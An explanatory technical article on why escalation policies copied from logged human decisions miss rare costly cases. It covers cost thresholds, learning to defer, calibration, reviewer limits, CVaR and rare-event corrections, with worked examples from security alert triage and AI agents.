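# Why escalation policies learned from logged human choices fail on rare costly cases

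## What is an escalation policy, and how is one learned from past human choices?

An escalation policy is a rule that decides which cases an automated system handles alone and which it escalates to a person. Many organisations have records of their staff making this choice thousands or even millions of times. A model can learn a policy by training to predict those recorded choices, which requires no new labelling. This method is called imitation learning or behaviour cloning, and it produces a copied policy. A copied policy can agree with the record on nearly every case and still act alone on the few where a mistake is very expensive.

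Monitoring software that detects an odd login at a company might raise an alert titled "Unfamiliar sign-in properties". An analyst in a security operations centre (the team that watches networks for attacks) reads the alert and either closes it or places it in an investigation, which goes to the affected company with suggested repairs. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes this routine at the security firm Sophos, where a model trained on the analysts' past actions closes some alerts before anyone sees them. Opening a harmless alert wastes a little of an analyst's time, but closing a real one can leave an intruder inside the network. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) instructs a language model to triage alerts and warns it that a closed alert may get no further human review, and that missing an attack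 is substantially worse than escalating a harmless event.

The same decision arises in content moderation, at child-welfare hotlines and in AI agents that ask permission before they act. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, study when a moderation system should accept a language model's verdict and when it should send the case to a human reviewer. Hotline workers in the United States decide which of more than 4.1 million calls a year warrant a home visit, according to *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019). Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

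### What a log holds and what it lacks

A log is a table with one row per past case. Each row holds the case's features (what the system knew when the case arrived), the logged choice (whether a human escalated the case) and sometimes an outcome label (what actually happened). Turcotte and colleagues' example alert has an identifier, the detector and rule that raised it, a severity of 0.75, a title, a creation time, a list of the users, machines or programs involved, a customer number and links to any investigation it joined.

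*AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) uses wider rows, with 5 categorical columns, such as the product and the detector, and 67 numerical ones. The rows also include the customer's grade for the alert (true positive, false positive or benign positive) and the customer's remedial action, where these exist. A few logs also record how analysts reached their verdicts. *CORTEX* (2025) draws on several thousand investigations that include the analysts' tool queries and intermediate reasoning.

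The outcome is the least trustworthy of these columns. At Sophos, an investigated alert generally gets its label after the review and repair work, but a closed alert is labelled "benign" immediately. That label only records the analyst's choice and is no evidence that the alert was harmless. Turcotte and colleagues add that mislabelled alerts come to light mostly through customer reports, which cannot include the ones that nobody noticed. Freitas and Gharib drop every incident without a grade before they train their triage model. *CORTEX* puts alerts with the verdict "Undetermined" in the non-actionable class, together with alerts that analysts judged harmless.

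At the hotlines, a home visit and a record of what it led to exist only if a call worker screens the call in. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) plots each screened-out call as a question mark. This pattern, in which outcomes exist only for cases where people made one particular choice, is usually called selective labels. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, point to two further gaps. The hotline's data omit what the caller said, which is crucial information for the call worker, and organisations often record only one person's decision per case, so there is no second opinion to compare it with. The cost of a wrong decision is usually missing too. For example, a row shows that an analyst closed an alert, but not what a wrong closure would cost.

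### Three training targets

Models trained on the same log can be quite different, depending on whether they learn to predict the logged choice, the outcome, or the cost of each action.

A copied policy is learned by predicting the logged human choice D from the features x of each past case. The trained model estimates P(D = 1 | x), the probability that a person would escalate a case with those features. For a new case, the system computes this probability and acts alone if it falls below a cut-off. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) presents a coding agent that partly uses this method to decide when to check in with the developer. A logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) takes 13 features of each proposed action, including the size of the edit, its security sensitivity and the number of earlier approvals and denials, and the agent updates the weights after every decision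 the developer makes. For example, the agent asks less often about a utility file in later sessions after five approvals, and more often about a file that defines an interface after three denials.

Such a model is scored on how often it agrees with people's choices. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, trained a model to predict which personal data people would let an AI agent share, using a study with 205 participants. It matched their choices 85.1% of the time. Participants often granted too much access or too little, so some of those matches repeated a participant's mistake.

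An outcome model instead predicts harm by estimating P(Y = 1 | x), where Y is the outcome label. Risk tools for child-welfare hotlines use later events, such as a child's placement in foster care, as Y. De-Arteaga and colleagues object that placement is only a proxy for what the call worker wants to know, which is whether the child is at risk. Some children at risk get help that never separates the family. A home visit can also lower the risk, which changes the outcome the model learns from. In their data, workers treated some calls as high-risk that a model trained on placement did not rate as high-risk. Logged choices can therefore have an advantage over outcome labels, because people sometimes respond to dangers that the labels do not capture.

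The cost of each action is the most demanding target because it requires both an outcome and a price. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) give every training case a list of costs, one for each answer the system could give and one for passing the case to an expert. They then train a model to pick the option with the lowest expected cost. For a security alert, the list needs only the cost of closing it and the cost of a review. Bachar and colleagues priced a review from reviewers' time and hourly pay, and an uncaught error from the customers a business would lose because of it. In their experiments, an error costs only about 1.6 times as much as a review. In a rare costly case, by contrast, acting without review causes a loss far larger than the price of the review.

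### Errors, probabilities and abstaining

A missed escalation is a costly case on which the system acts alone, and a needless escalation is a harmless case that it sends to a person. If "escalate" is the positive answer, a missed escalation is a false negative and a needless one is a false positive. Some papers reverse these names. Bachar and colleagues, for example, treat trusting the model as the positive answer, which makes a missed escalation a false positive. The two errors rarely have equally serious consequences. Shukla and colleagues estimate that a needless check-in takes two seconds of a developer's time, whereas a missed one lets an unreviewed interface change go out in the product.

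Turcotte and colleagues test their model on past alerts and measure its errors against analysts' decisions. They count a false negative when the model closes an alert that an analyst had placed in an investigation. If the analyst and the model both close an alert about a real attack, the model is counted as correct.

The base rate is the share of all cases that are costly. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the cases given a 5% chance of harm, for example, about 5% should turn out harmful. Estimates can be accurate on average and still be miscalibrated. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) used the escalation rates of OpenAI's language model GPT-5-mini to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The estimate averaged 80%, close to the true accuracy of 78%, but for particular groups of cases it ranged from 38 percentage points too low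 to 27 too high.

In selective prediction, a model withholds its answer when its confidence is low. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) defines a selective classifier as a pair of functions, one that makes the prediction and one that decides whether to release it. In practice, the second function applies a cut-off to a confidence score. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk is the average loss on those cases. Performance then depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, which overall accuracy does not measure. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems that audit patient records and escalate some audits to a clinician. On their own, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review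 of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 of 29.6%.

However, confidence does not measure how bad a mistake would be. A system may be rightly 99% sure that an alert is harmless, and the remaining 1% chance of harm may still justify a review.

Learning to defer brings the person into the calculation. It means training a model to decide which cases to pass to a human or another expert, given how well each performs. Mozannar and Sontag train two functions together, a classifier h that answers the case and a rejector r that decides who answers. They minimise

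L(h, r) = E[ ℓ(x, y, h(x)) · 1{r(x) = 0} + ℓ_exp(x, y, m) · 1{r(x) = 1} ],

where y is the true answer, m is the expert's answer, ℓ is the cost when the classifier answers and ℓ_exp the cost when the expert does. Each 1{...} equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise, so every case incurs exactly one of the two costs. If all wrong answers cost the same and asking is free, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. The method needs y as well as m for its training cases. A log that holds only decisions to escalate or not may contain neither.

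### A worked example

Suppose 100,000 cases arrive and 200 of them are costly, a base rate of 0.2%. One review costs R = 1 and one missed escalation costs C = 1,000. People escalated 2,000 cases, including 120 of the 200 costly ones. Assume that a review always catches a costly case, which is generous to the reviewers, and that acting alone on a harmless case costs nothing.

| Policy | Reviews | Missed escalations | Total cost |
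|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | 0 | 200 | 200,000 |
| Always escalate | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| The human record | 2,000 | 80 | 82,000 |
| Perfect foresight | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The human choices cost 2,000 × 1 + 80 × 1,000 = 82,000, and the 80 misses account for almost 98% of that. The 1,880 needless escalations together cost less than two misses. The total is only 18% lower than the cost of reviewing everything, and a model that reproduced the human choices exactly would also cost 82,000. If outcomes are logged only after a review, the log contains 120 costly cases, 1,880 harmless ones and 98,000 rows with no outcome, which include the other 80 costly cases.

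It matters whether a model is trained to predict the logged choice or the outcome. Suppose people escalate one type of case in this set 2 times in 100, and it proves costly 1 time in 100. A model of the logged choice gives it a score of 2%, so with a cut-off at one half the system acts alone every time. A model of the outcome gives 1%, which also looks low. But acting alone has an average cost of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, while a review costs 1, so every case of this type should go to a person. The 1% chance of harm is above the cost threshold, which is the probability above which escalating has a lower average cost than acting alone.

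A policy that copies a log like this one can fail on the rare costly cases for four reasons. Costly examples are few, and ordinary training gives a miss with a loss of 1,000 the same weight as a needless review with a loss of 1. People's choices contain errors, such as the 80 misses, and a faithful copy repeats them. When people acted without a review, the log often doesn't record whether harm followed or what a review would have found. Finally, the cases, the people or the system can change after training, until the old choices are a poor guide to the new cases.

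## When is a case worth escalating if a miss costs far more than a review?

In the worked example, where a review costs R = 1 and a missed escalation costs C = 1,000, a case with a 1% chance of harm was worth a review. To find the lowest chance of harm that still justifies one, compare the average costs of the two options. Let h be the probability that acting alone on a case causes harm. If the system acts, it causes a loss of C with probability h and no loss otherwise, so acting costs h × C on average. If it escalates, the organisation pays R and, by assumption for now, the reviewer catches any harm. Escalating is cheaper when

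h × C > R, which is the same as h > R/C.

The cost threshold is therefore R/C, or 0.1% in the example. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so an organisation that cannot put a price on a miss can still use the rule if it can judge how many reviews it would pay for to prevent one miss.

The base rate in the example is 0.2%, twice the threshold, so a system that could not tell the cases apart should escalate all of them. A model saves money only by finding cases with a risk below 0.1%. Suppose a model splits the 100,000 cases into two groups. The 20,000 higher-risk cases have h = 0.9% and include 180 of the 200 costly ones. The other 80,000 have h = 0.025% and include the remaining 20. A review prevents an average loss of 9 in the higher-risk group and 0.25 in the lower-risk group, so the best policy escalates only the higher-risk group. More than 99% of those escalations are needless,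 but the policy costs 20,000 + 20 × 1,000 = 40,000, less than half the 82,000 that the human choices cost.

### Chow's rule and Elkan's threshold

C. K. Chow derived this rule for character-recognition systems that could reject a character instead of guessing. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* traces the optimal rule to Chow's 1957 paper, and the relation between error rate and rejection rate to the better-known 1970 paper. Hellman and Raviv restated the rule in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (1970). The system finds the most probable class and rejects the case if the probability of error exceeds 1 − t, where t depends on the relative costs of errors and rejections. If a correct answer costs nothing, 1 − t equals R/C, the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. Franc, Prusa and Voracek give a more general form in *Optimal strategies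 for reject option classifiers* (2021), in which the system abstains whenever the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the cost of abstaining. An escalation policy that follows this rule escalates a case when h × C > R.

Chow's systems can make either decision automatically, while the escalation policies in this example have only one automatic action. With two classes and a relative rejection cost c, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule as "negative" if the probability of the positive class is below c, "positive" if it is above 1 − c, and rejection in between. At c = 0.1%, such a classifier would also decide alone when the probability of harm was above 99.9%, but the escalation policies would still send that case to a person.

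Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from a table of four costs. Let c(i, j) be the cost of choosing i when the truth is j, with 1 for "escalate" or "harmful" and 0 for "act" or "harmless". Escalating is at least as good as acting when

(1 − h) × c(1,0) + h × c(1,1) ≤ (1 − h) × c(0,0) + h × c(0,1).

Solving for h gives the threshold

h* = [c(1,0) − c(0,0)] / [c(1,0) − c(0,0) + c(0,1) − c(1,1)].

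A review costs R whether or not the case is harmful, so c(1,0) = c(1,1) = R. Acting costs nothing on a harmless case and C on a harmful one. The formula then reduces to R/(R + C − R) = R/C.

Giving every correct decision a cost of zero is an easy mistake to make in this table. Elkan found it in a widely used set of German credit data, where refusing a loan costs 0 if the applicant would have defaulted and 1 if not, although the bank's cash flow is the same either way. In an escalation policy, the same mistake sets c(1,1) to zero and changes the threshold from R/C to R/(R + C). The change hardly matters when C is 1,000 times R. But it lowers the threshold from 62.5% to 38.5% when C is 1.6 times R, the ratio Bachar and colleagues estimated for content moderation.

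Elkan also notes that standard learning methods maximize accuracy and implicitly use a threshold of 50%. That threshold is 500 times too high for the example.

### Small errors in the estimate of harm

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju express the rule in terms of confidence. Their system estimates the probability p that its answer is right, which equals 1 − h if a wrong answer is what causes harm. Their first theorem concerns a perfectly calibrated system with a review cost c_ℓ and an error cost c_w. It should escalate whenever p falls below

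τ* = 1 − c_ℓ/c_w,

which is 99.9% in the example. They prove that no other threshold has an equally low expected cost. Strictly, this requires some cases with confidence close to τ*, because otherwise nearby thresholds lead to identical decisions.

Their second theorem adds a constant bias μ, so that the system's estimate is p + μ. It then escalates when p < τ* − μ, as if it had applied the wrong threshold to the true probability. To find the effect on cost, they take the derivative of expected cost with respect to the threshold τ, which is

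f(τ) × [c_ℓ − (1 − τ) × c_w],

where f(τ) is the density of cases at that level of confidence. The derivative is negative below τ* and positive above it. Expected cost therefore rises as the threshold moves away from τ* in either direction, and so it rises with the size of the bias.

The theorem allows overconfidence and underconfidence to have different costs. If the system is overconfident by one percentage point, its effective threshold falls from 99.9% to 98.9%, and it acts alone on cases with up to a 1.1% chance of harm. In the two-group example, it would act alone on all 100,000 cases and cause 200 misses, for a total cost of 200,000. If it were underconfident by one point, it would escalate every case, for a total cost of 100,000. With correct estimates, the total cost would be 40,000.

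The same one-point error would barely matter if a miss cost four times as much as a review, the ratio in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's prompting experiments. The threshold would move from 75% to 74%, and the worst affected case would cost 0.26 × 4 = 1.04 reviews instead of 1. An error of size e in the estimate of h can waste at most e × C on a case, so one percentage point can waste up to 0.04 of a review at a cost ratio of 4 and up to 10 reviews at a ratio of 1,000.

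Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, proves a similar limit for the average across cases. The average waste is at most the loss from an error multiplied by the average absolute error in the estimated probability. In the example, an average estimation error of 0.1 percentage points would allow a waste of up to one review per case, which equals the cost of reviewing everything. The actual waste may be much lower, because an estimation error adds waste only when it moves a case across the threshold.

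Errors that make dangerous cases look safe are especially harmful. Shaikh simulated this by giving some of the queries a model would get wrong the same signals as those it would get right. When 30% of the failures looked like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and requests for help fell from 47% to 37% of queries.

Calibration is not enough either. A model that gives every case in the example a 0.2% chance of harm is perfectly calibrated, but it leads the system to escalate everything, which costs 60,000 more than using the model that separates the two groups.

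A single threshold may not be the best rule if the probabilities are wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* examines models fitted by choosing the parameters that make the training data most probable. If such a model can represent the true probabilities, applying the cost threshold to its estimates becomes optimal as the data grow. Otherwise, the best solution depends on the cost ratio, so a model that fits well overall may be a poor choice for decisions at a 0.1% threshold.

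When a model's probabilities are inaccurate, changing the cut-off is sometimes enough. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple kind of probability model, tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 while still ranking the cases correctly. Elkan advises finding by experiment the score that corresponds to the true threshold. If that threshold is 0.1%, the experiment needs many cases with known outcomes.

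### Reviewers who miss harm or run out of time

So far the reviewer has caught every costly case. Suppose instead that a reviewer catches harm with probability q. Escalating then costs R + (1 − q) × h × C, because some harm gets through after the review. This is less than h × C when

h > R/(q × C).

If reviewers catch only half of errors (q = 0.5), the threshold in the example doubles to 0.2%, which is the base rate. Reviewing all 100,000 cases then costs 100,000 for the reviews plus 100 × 1,000 for the missed errors. The total is 200,000, the same as reviewing none. The threshold can also rise above 100%, and then no case is worth reviewing. At the moderation cost ratio, where a miss costs 1.6 times as much as a review, this happens when reviewers catch less than 62.5% of errors.

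The relevant q is the share of harmful cases that the reviewer catches, which can be much lower than the reviewer's overall accuracy. Shaikh measured this difference on 257 programming tasks, with a larger language model instead of a person as the backup for a small one. The larger model solved 80.9% of all the tasks, but only 55.7% (54 of 97) of those the small model had failed.

Putting 80.9% into the formula gives a threshold of 0.12%, and 55.7% gives 0.18%. The best policy in the two-group example escalates the same 20,000 cases at either threshold, but the number of costly cases that get past the reviewer rises from about 34 at 80.9% to about 80 at 55.7%. No choice of threshold can prevent those losses.

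Reviewers also have limited time. Franc and colleagues prove that capping the share of cases a system may escalate leads to the same kind of rule as imposing a penalty for each escalated case. The system ranks cases by expected loss and escalates from the top until it reaches the cap. If several cases tie at the cut-off, it can choose among them at random.

Suppose that reviewers have time for only 10,000 of the 20,000 higher-risk cases. Each review now costs more than the reviewer's pay, because it leaves another case with an expected loss of 9 unreviewed. Reviewing that other case would have saved 9 − 1 = 8. If λ is this added price, the rule becomes

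h > (R + λ)/(q × C).

With q = 1 and λ = 8, the threshold is 0.9%, which equals the risk of the higher-risk group. The added price can also guide hiring, because extra reviewers would be worth paying for if they cost less than 9 per review. λ is zero when reviewers are idle.

*Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) derives such a price for a chatbot backed by one human agent. Unresolved tasks of each type join a queue, and the operator can spend more on the chatbot to keep tasks out of it. The "shadow congestion cost" of a type is the extra chatbot spending that one more unresolved task makes necessary. The paper's constraints imply that, among the types the agent serves, this price is proportional to the average handling time, so a case that takes twice as long to review should carry twice the added price.

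### Costs that differ by case

Some misses are much worse than others, and some reviews take longer. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which each case x has its own rejection cost. With separate review and miss costs as well, the rule is to escalate when

h(x) × C(x) > R(x).

Whether a case is worth escalating depends on the size of the possible loss as well as its probability. If a review costs 1, an action with a 0.01% chance of losing 100,000 is worth reviewing because its expected loss is 10, while an action with a 5% chance of losing 10 is not, because its expected loss is only 0.5.

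Elkan works with the example of a bank that approves or refuses card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment brings a benefit of $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a payment of x dollars costs x if it is fraudulent and earns 0.02x if it is legitimate. The bank should refuse when the probability of fraud exceeds

(20 + 0.02x)/(40 + 1.02x).

This threshold is about 40% for a $10 payment, 15% for $100 and 2% for $10,000. It never falls much below 2%, because refusing a larger legitimate payment also loses more income.

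The bank knows the size of each payment in advance, but many systems have to predict the loss. In *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (2001), Elkan summarises work with B. Zadrozny on problems where both the probability and the cost are unknown for a new case, so a system must estimate both. An error in C(x) can be as serious as an error in h(x). If the system underestimates the loss by half, it escalates only when the probability of harm is at least twice the proper threshold.

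### A choice repeated during a task

An AI agent can ask for help at many points in a task. Shaikh analyses a small language model that writes an answer in T steps and can hand the task to a larger model after any step. B_t is the small model's estimate, at step t, of the probability that its final answer will be right. Handing over carries a one-time penalty of γ, each further step a penalty of κ, and a wrong final answer a penalty of L. The larger model is right with probability q.

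Handing over now has an expected cost of γ + (1 − q) × L. Finishing alone costs (T − t) × κ + (1 − B_t) × L. Setting the two equal gives a rule to escalate when

B_t < q − γ/L + (T − t) × κ/L.

The term q is the larger model's chance of success. If handovers and further steps were both free, the small model should escalate whenever its own chance of success was below q. The term γ/L is the increase in the chance of success needed to offset the handover's cost, so a higher handover cost lowers the threshold. The last term reflects the cost of the remaining T − t steps, which an early handover saves. It raises the threshold early in the task and shrinks to zero at the end. If the larger model is always right, the threshold at the last step is 1 − γ/L, which matches DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's first theorem.

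Here q is the chance that the larger model is right, whereas for a reviewer who looks for harm it is the chance of catching it. The larger model replaces the small model's answer, so it can introduce an error where the small model was right. At the last step, the rule is to escalate when the chance of error, 1 − B_t, is greater than γ/L + (1 − q). If γ/L is 0.1% and the larger model is right 99% of the time, the threshold is 1.1%. A reviewer who catches 99% of harm and leaves harmless cases alone would raise the threshold only from 0.1% to 0.101%.

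The formula also compares escalating now only with finishing alone, so it leaves out the option of taking one more step, learning something and then deciding. Shaikh includes this option by working backwards from the last step. At each earlier step, the method compares the cost of escalating now with the cost of one more step plus the average cost of the best decision afterwards. If the signals at different steps are independent given whether the answer will turn out right, the best policy is still a threshold on B_t at every step.

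In a 40-step simulation, the simple formula set the first threshold at 82.8%, although the model began with a 60% chance of success. It escalated 62% of queries at the first step and 68% overall, and 93.4% of the final answers were right. The policy that allowed for waiting escalated 40% of queries and used less computation, and 96.0% of its final answers were right. Its threshold stayed between 2% and 8% until the last step, when it rose to 75%.

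Shaikh's model is a poor fit for agents whose intermediate steps have consequences, because all of its losses come from the final answer. An agent that deletes a file halfway through a task may cause the whole loss at that point. Evidence that arrives later cannot prevent that loss, so the agent should compare h × C with R before deleting the file.

### Average cost or the worst outcomes

Minimising expected cost treats one miss as being as bad as 1,000 reviews. This is reasonable for an organisation that handles many cases and can absorb each loss, but less so if one bad month could ruin it or cause harm that later savings cannot repair.

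An alternative is to minimise conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst few percent of outcomes. For a total loss Z and a tail share a, such as 5%, the definition is

CVaR = min over η of { η + E[max(Z − η, 0)]/a }.

At the minimum, η is the loss at which the worst 5% of outcomes begins, and the second term adds the average excess over η within that 5%.

Suppose the 100,000 cases arrive every month and the system escalates only the 20,000 higher-risk ones, to reviewers who catch all harm. It misses an average of 20 costly cases a month, so reviews and misses together cost an average of 40,000. If the misses are independent, the worst 5% of months average about 30 misses and cost about 50,000. Suppose instead that all the misses share one cause, which produces 400 of them in one month out of 20 and none in the others. The average monthly cost is still 40,000, but the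 CVaR is 20,000 + 400 × 1,000 = 420,000. Reviewing everything costs 100,000 every month, so it has a lower CVaR but a higher expected cost. This is the best argument for CVaR, because the rule h × C > R doesn't account for misses that arrive together.

The main objection to this protection is that reviewing everything costs 2 million over 20 months, while the selective policy costs 800,000, including the bad month. If 400 misses in one month are worse than 400 spread over several years, the organisation can assign a higher cost to such a month and still minimise expected cost.

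The organisation also chooses the tail share. If it averages over the worst 25% of months instead of the worst 5%, the two policies tie at 100,000, and with any larger share the selective policy has the lower CVaR. The result also depends on whether CVaR is measured over months or single cases. Over single cases, the worst 5% cost an average of about 5 each under the selective policy and 1 each under full review. Full review then has the lower CVaR even if the misses are independent, because CVaR leaves out the cost of the other 95% of reviews.

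CVaR therefore makes more sense as a limit on monthly or yearly losses, used alongside expected cost, than as a replacement for expected cost. Even then, CVaR is hard to estimate, because two years of monthly records contain only about one month from the worst 5%.

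## Why can a policy agree with people on almost every case and still miss the costly ones?

Organisations usually test a copied policy by counting how often it makes the same choice as the people in the log. A policy can score very well on this test and still miss most of the costly cases. In the running example, 200 of the 100,000 cases are costly, a review costs 1 and a miss costs 1,000. Suppose Policy A escalates 1,200 cases, including 1,000 that people also escalated, and catches 40 of the costly ones. Policy B escalates 10,000 cases, including 1,800 that people also escalated, and catches 180 of the costly ones.

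| Policy | Escalated | Also escalated by people | Costly cases caught | Agreement | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human record | 2,000 | 2,000 | 120 | 100% | 82,000 |
| Policy A | 1,200 | 1,000 | 40 | 98.8% | 161,200 |
| Never escalate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | 200,000 |
| Policy B | 10,000 | 1,800 | 180 | 91.6% | 30,000 |

Policy A disagrees with people on 1,200 cases: 1,000 that only people escalated and 200 that only the policy escalated. Policy B disagrees with them on 8,400 cases, seven times as many, but costs less than a fifth as much. Compared with policy A, it adds the cost of 8,800 reviews but avoids 140 misses that would have cost 140,000 in total. Even a system that never escalates agrees with people more often than policy B does.

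People caught 120 costly cases and policy B catches 180, so people acted alone on at least 60 of the cases it catches. Each of those catches lowers policy B's agreement with people as much as a needless review does.

The same thing happens with real data. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, mention a mammography dataset on which a decision tree was about 97% accurate. Always predicting the more common class would have been right 97.68% of the time.

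A better test is the share of people's escalations that the policy repeats, which is 50% for policy A and 90% for policy B. But a policy that escalates everything gets a perfect score on this test, and the test leaves out the 80 costly cases that people missed.

### Two different objectives

Let d be P(D = 1 | x), the probability that the person escalates the case, which a copied policy estimates. Escalating agrees with the person with probability d, and acting alone agrees with probability 1 − d, so a policy maximises agreement by escalating when d > 1/2. To minimise cost, it should escalate when h, the probability of harm, is above R/C, or 0.1% in the example. The two rules differ in both the probability they use and the cut-off, and correcting only one isn't enough.

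If the organisation replaces d with h but keeps the cut-off at one half, the system never escalates in the two-group example, because h is at most 0.9% there. If it instead keeps d and lowers the cut-off to 0.1%, the system escalates every case that a person would escalate more than once in 1,000 times. This probably catches more costly cases, because people are usually somewhat more likely to escalate dangerous cases. But 0.1% has no special meaning for d, and finding the best cut-off would require outcome labels.

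There may be no good cut-off on d. If people escalate a safe kind of case 30% of the time and a dangerous kind 1% of the time, any cut-off that sends the dangerous kind to a person also sends the safe kind.

A policy can take costs into account and still have the wrong target. In their escalation experiments, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju define the correct answer as the human's preference. In their loan task, for example, the system is right if it predicts whether the application was approved, regardless of whether the borrower repaid. The "cost of an error" in their rule is therefore the cost of disagreeing with a person. This definition makes sense if the aim is to do what the person wants, but it doesn't measure harm that the person failed to foresee.

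### Why rare cases have little influence on training

Most classifiers learn probabilities by minimising the average log loss,

L = −(1/n) × Σ [ yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ) ],

where pᵢ is the model's probability for row i, and yᵢ is 1 if the person escalated (or, for an outcome model, if harm followed) and 0 otherwise. Each row counts once, whatever a mistake on it would cost. The expected loss is lowest when every pᵢ equals the true probability, so a flexible model with unlimited data would get the rare cases right. With limited data or a simpler model, some errors are unavoidable, and training favours the ones that raise the average least.

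Suppose the log contains 10,000 routine cases, of which people escalated 10%, and 100 dangerous cases, of which they escalated 60%. Half of the dangerous cases are costly. If a model predicts a 5% chance of escalation for the routine cases instead of 10%, its average log loss over the whole log rises by 0.020. If it predicts 2% for the dangerous cases instead of 60%, the average rises by only 0.017, so training penalizes this error less. If the system escalates only when the predicted chance is above one half, the error on the routine cases changes no decisions, but the error on the dangerous cases makes the system act alone on all 100, which raises their total cost from 100 to 50,000.

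Outcome models have this problem too. A model that gives every case a 0.2% chance of harm has an average log loss of 0.0144, and a model that separates the two risk groups has 0.0121. The difference is only 0.0023, but using the second model instead of the first reduces the cost of the best policy from 100,000 to 40,000.

### What a small number of events does to the estimates

King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, studied this problem with wars in mind. Their data had 303,814 rows, one for each pair of countries in each year, and only 1,042 of those pairs were at war. In logistic regression, the uncertainty of the estimated coefficients is

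V = [ Σ πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) xᵢ′xᵢ ]⁻¹,

where πᵢ is the probability of the event in row i and xᵢ is the row's features. A row with a probability of 10% adds 0.09 × xᵢ′xᵢ to the sum, and a row with a probability of 0.1% adds only about 0.001 × xᵢ′xᵢ. A useful model gives higher probabilities to the rows where the event happened, so those rows are more informative. King and Zeng advise researchers who have to pay for each row to collect every event, but seldom more than two to five times as many non-events. A log with 99,800 harmless cases and 200 costly ones therefore contains much less information than its size suggests.

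The estimates also tend to be too low. King and Zeng explain this with an example in which a single feature is usually higher for events than for non-events. Thousands of non-events are enough to estimate how high their values go, but five events probably don't include the lowest value an event can have, so the model places the boundary too high. In an escalation log, the missing examples would be the costly cases that look most like harmless ones.

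For a simple model with one feature whose effect is known, King and Zeng give the approximate bias in the constant term, β₀, as

E(β̂₀ − β₀) ≈ (π̄ − 0.5) / [n × π̄ × (1 − π̄)],

where n is the number of rows and π̄ is the average probability of the event. For rare events this is close to −1 divided by twice the number of events. With 200 costly cases in 100,000 rows, the bias is −0.0025, which makes the estimated odds of harm about 0.25% too low. With 2 costly cases in 1,000 rows, the base rate is the same but the odds are about 22% too low. That is enough to move a case with a 0.12% chance of harm below the 0.1% threshold. The bias is therefore negligible for the example as a whole but can matter when a model is fitted to a small part of the log. King and Zeng expect larger effects in models with many parameters, such as neural networks.

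Correcting the coefficients does not remove the whole problem, because a probability calculated from uncertain coefficients is also too low on average. King and Zeng recommend adding

(0.5 − π) × π × (1 − π) × v,

where π is the estimated probability for the case and v is the variance of its estimated log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). If a model estimates a 0.08% chance of harm with a variance of 0.64, the correction raises the estimate to 0.106%, and the case should go to a person. The estimate rises because harm could be much more likely than 0.08% but can't be much less likely in absolute terms.

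In one of King and Zeng's simulations, the event occurred in about 30 of 20,000 rows (0.15%). Their method's risk estimates differed from those of ordinary logistic regression by up to 1.8 percentage points. That is 18 times the threshold in the example, but the largest gaps probably occur at high risks, where either estimate would lead to escalation.

### Reweighting, resampling and logit adjustment

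The usual remedies make the rare class count for more. Reweighting multiplies the loss on each rare example by a constant. Resampling copies rare examples or deletes common ones. Elkan proved how large the change should be. Suppose a learning method uses a threshold of p₀ and the decision calls for p\*. The number of harmless examples, or their weight, should be multiplied by

[p\*/(1 − p\*)] × [(1 − p₀)/p₀].

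With p₀ = 50% and p\* = 0.1%, the factor is 1/999. The organisation can get the same effect by giving each costly example a weight of 999 or by deleting all but about 100 of the 99,800 harmless rows.

Many practitioners instead balance the classes so that each has the same total weight. In the example, this means multiplying the weight of each harmless case by 1/499, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.2%, the base rate. Balancing therefore amounts to assuming that a miss costs 500 times as much as a review, whatever the real costs are.

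Balancing also changes the probabilities. The odds of harm come out 499 times too high, so a case with a 0.1% chance of harm gets a score of about 33%. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) warns that rebalanced models are suitable for decisions at the chosen threshold but don't give unbiased probabilities. A team that balances the data and then also lowers the cut-off to 0.1% has corrected for rarity twice, and the system will escalate almost everything. King and Zeng's "prior correction" undoes the change for logistic regression by subtracting

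ln{ [(1 − τ)/τ] × [ȳ/(1 − ȳ)] }

from the constant term, where τ is the true share of events and ȳ is their share in the training sample. For the balanced example, this is ln 499, or about 6.2.

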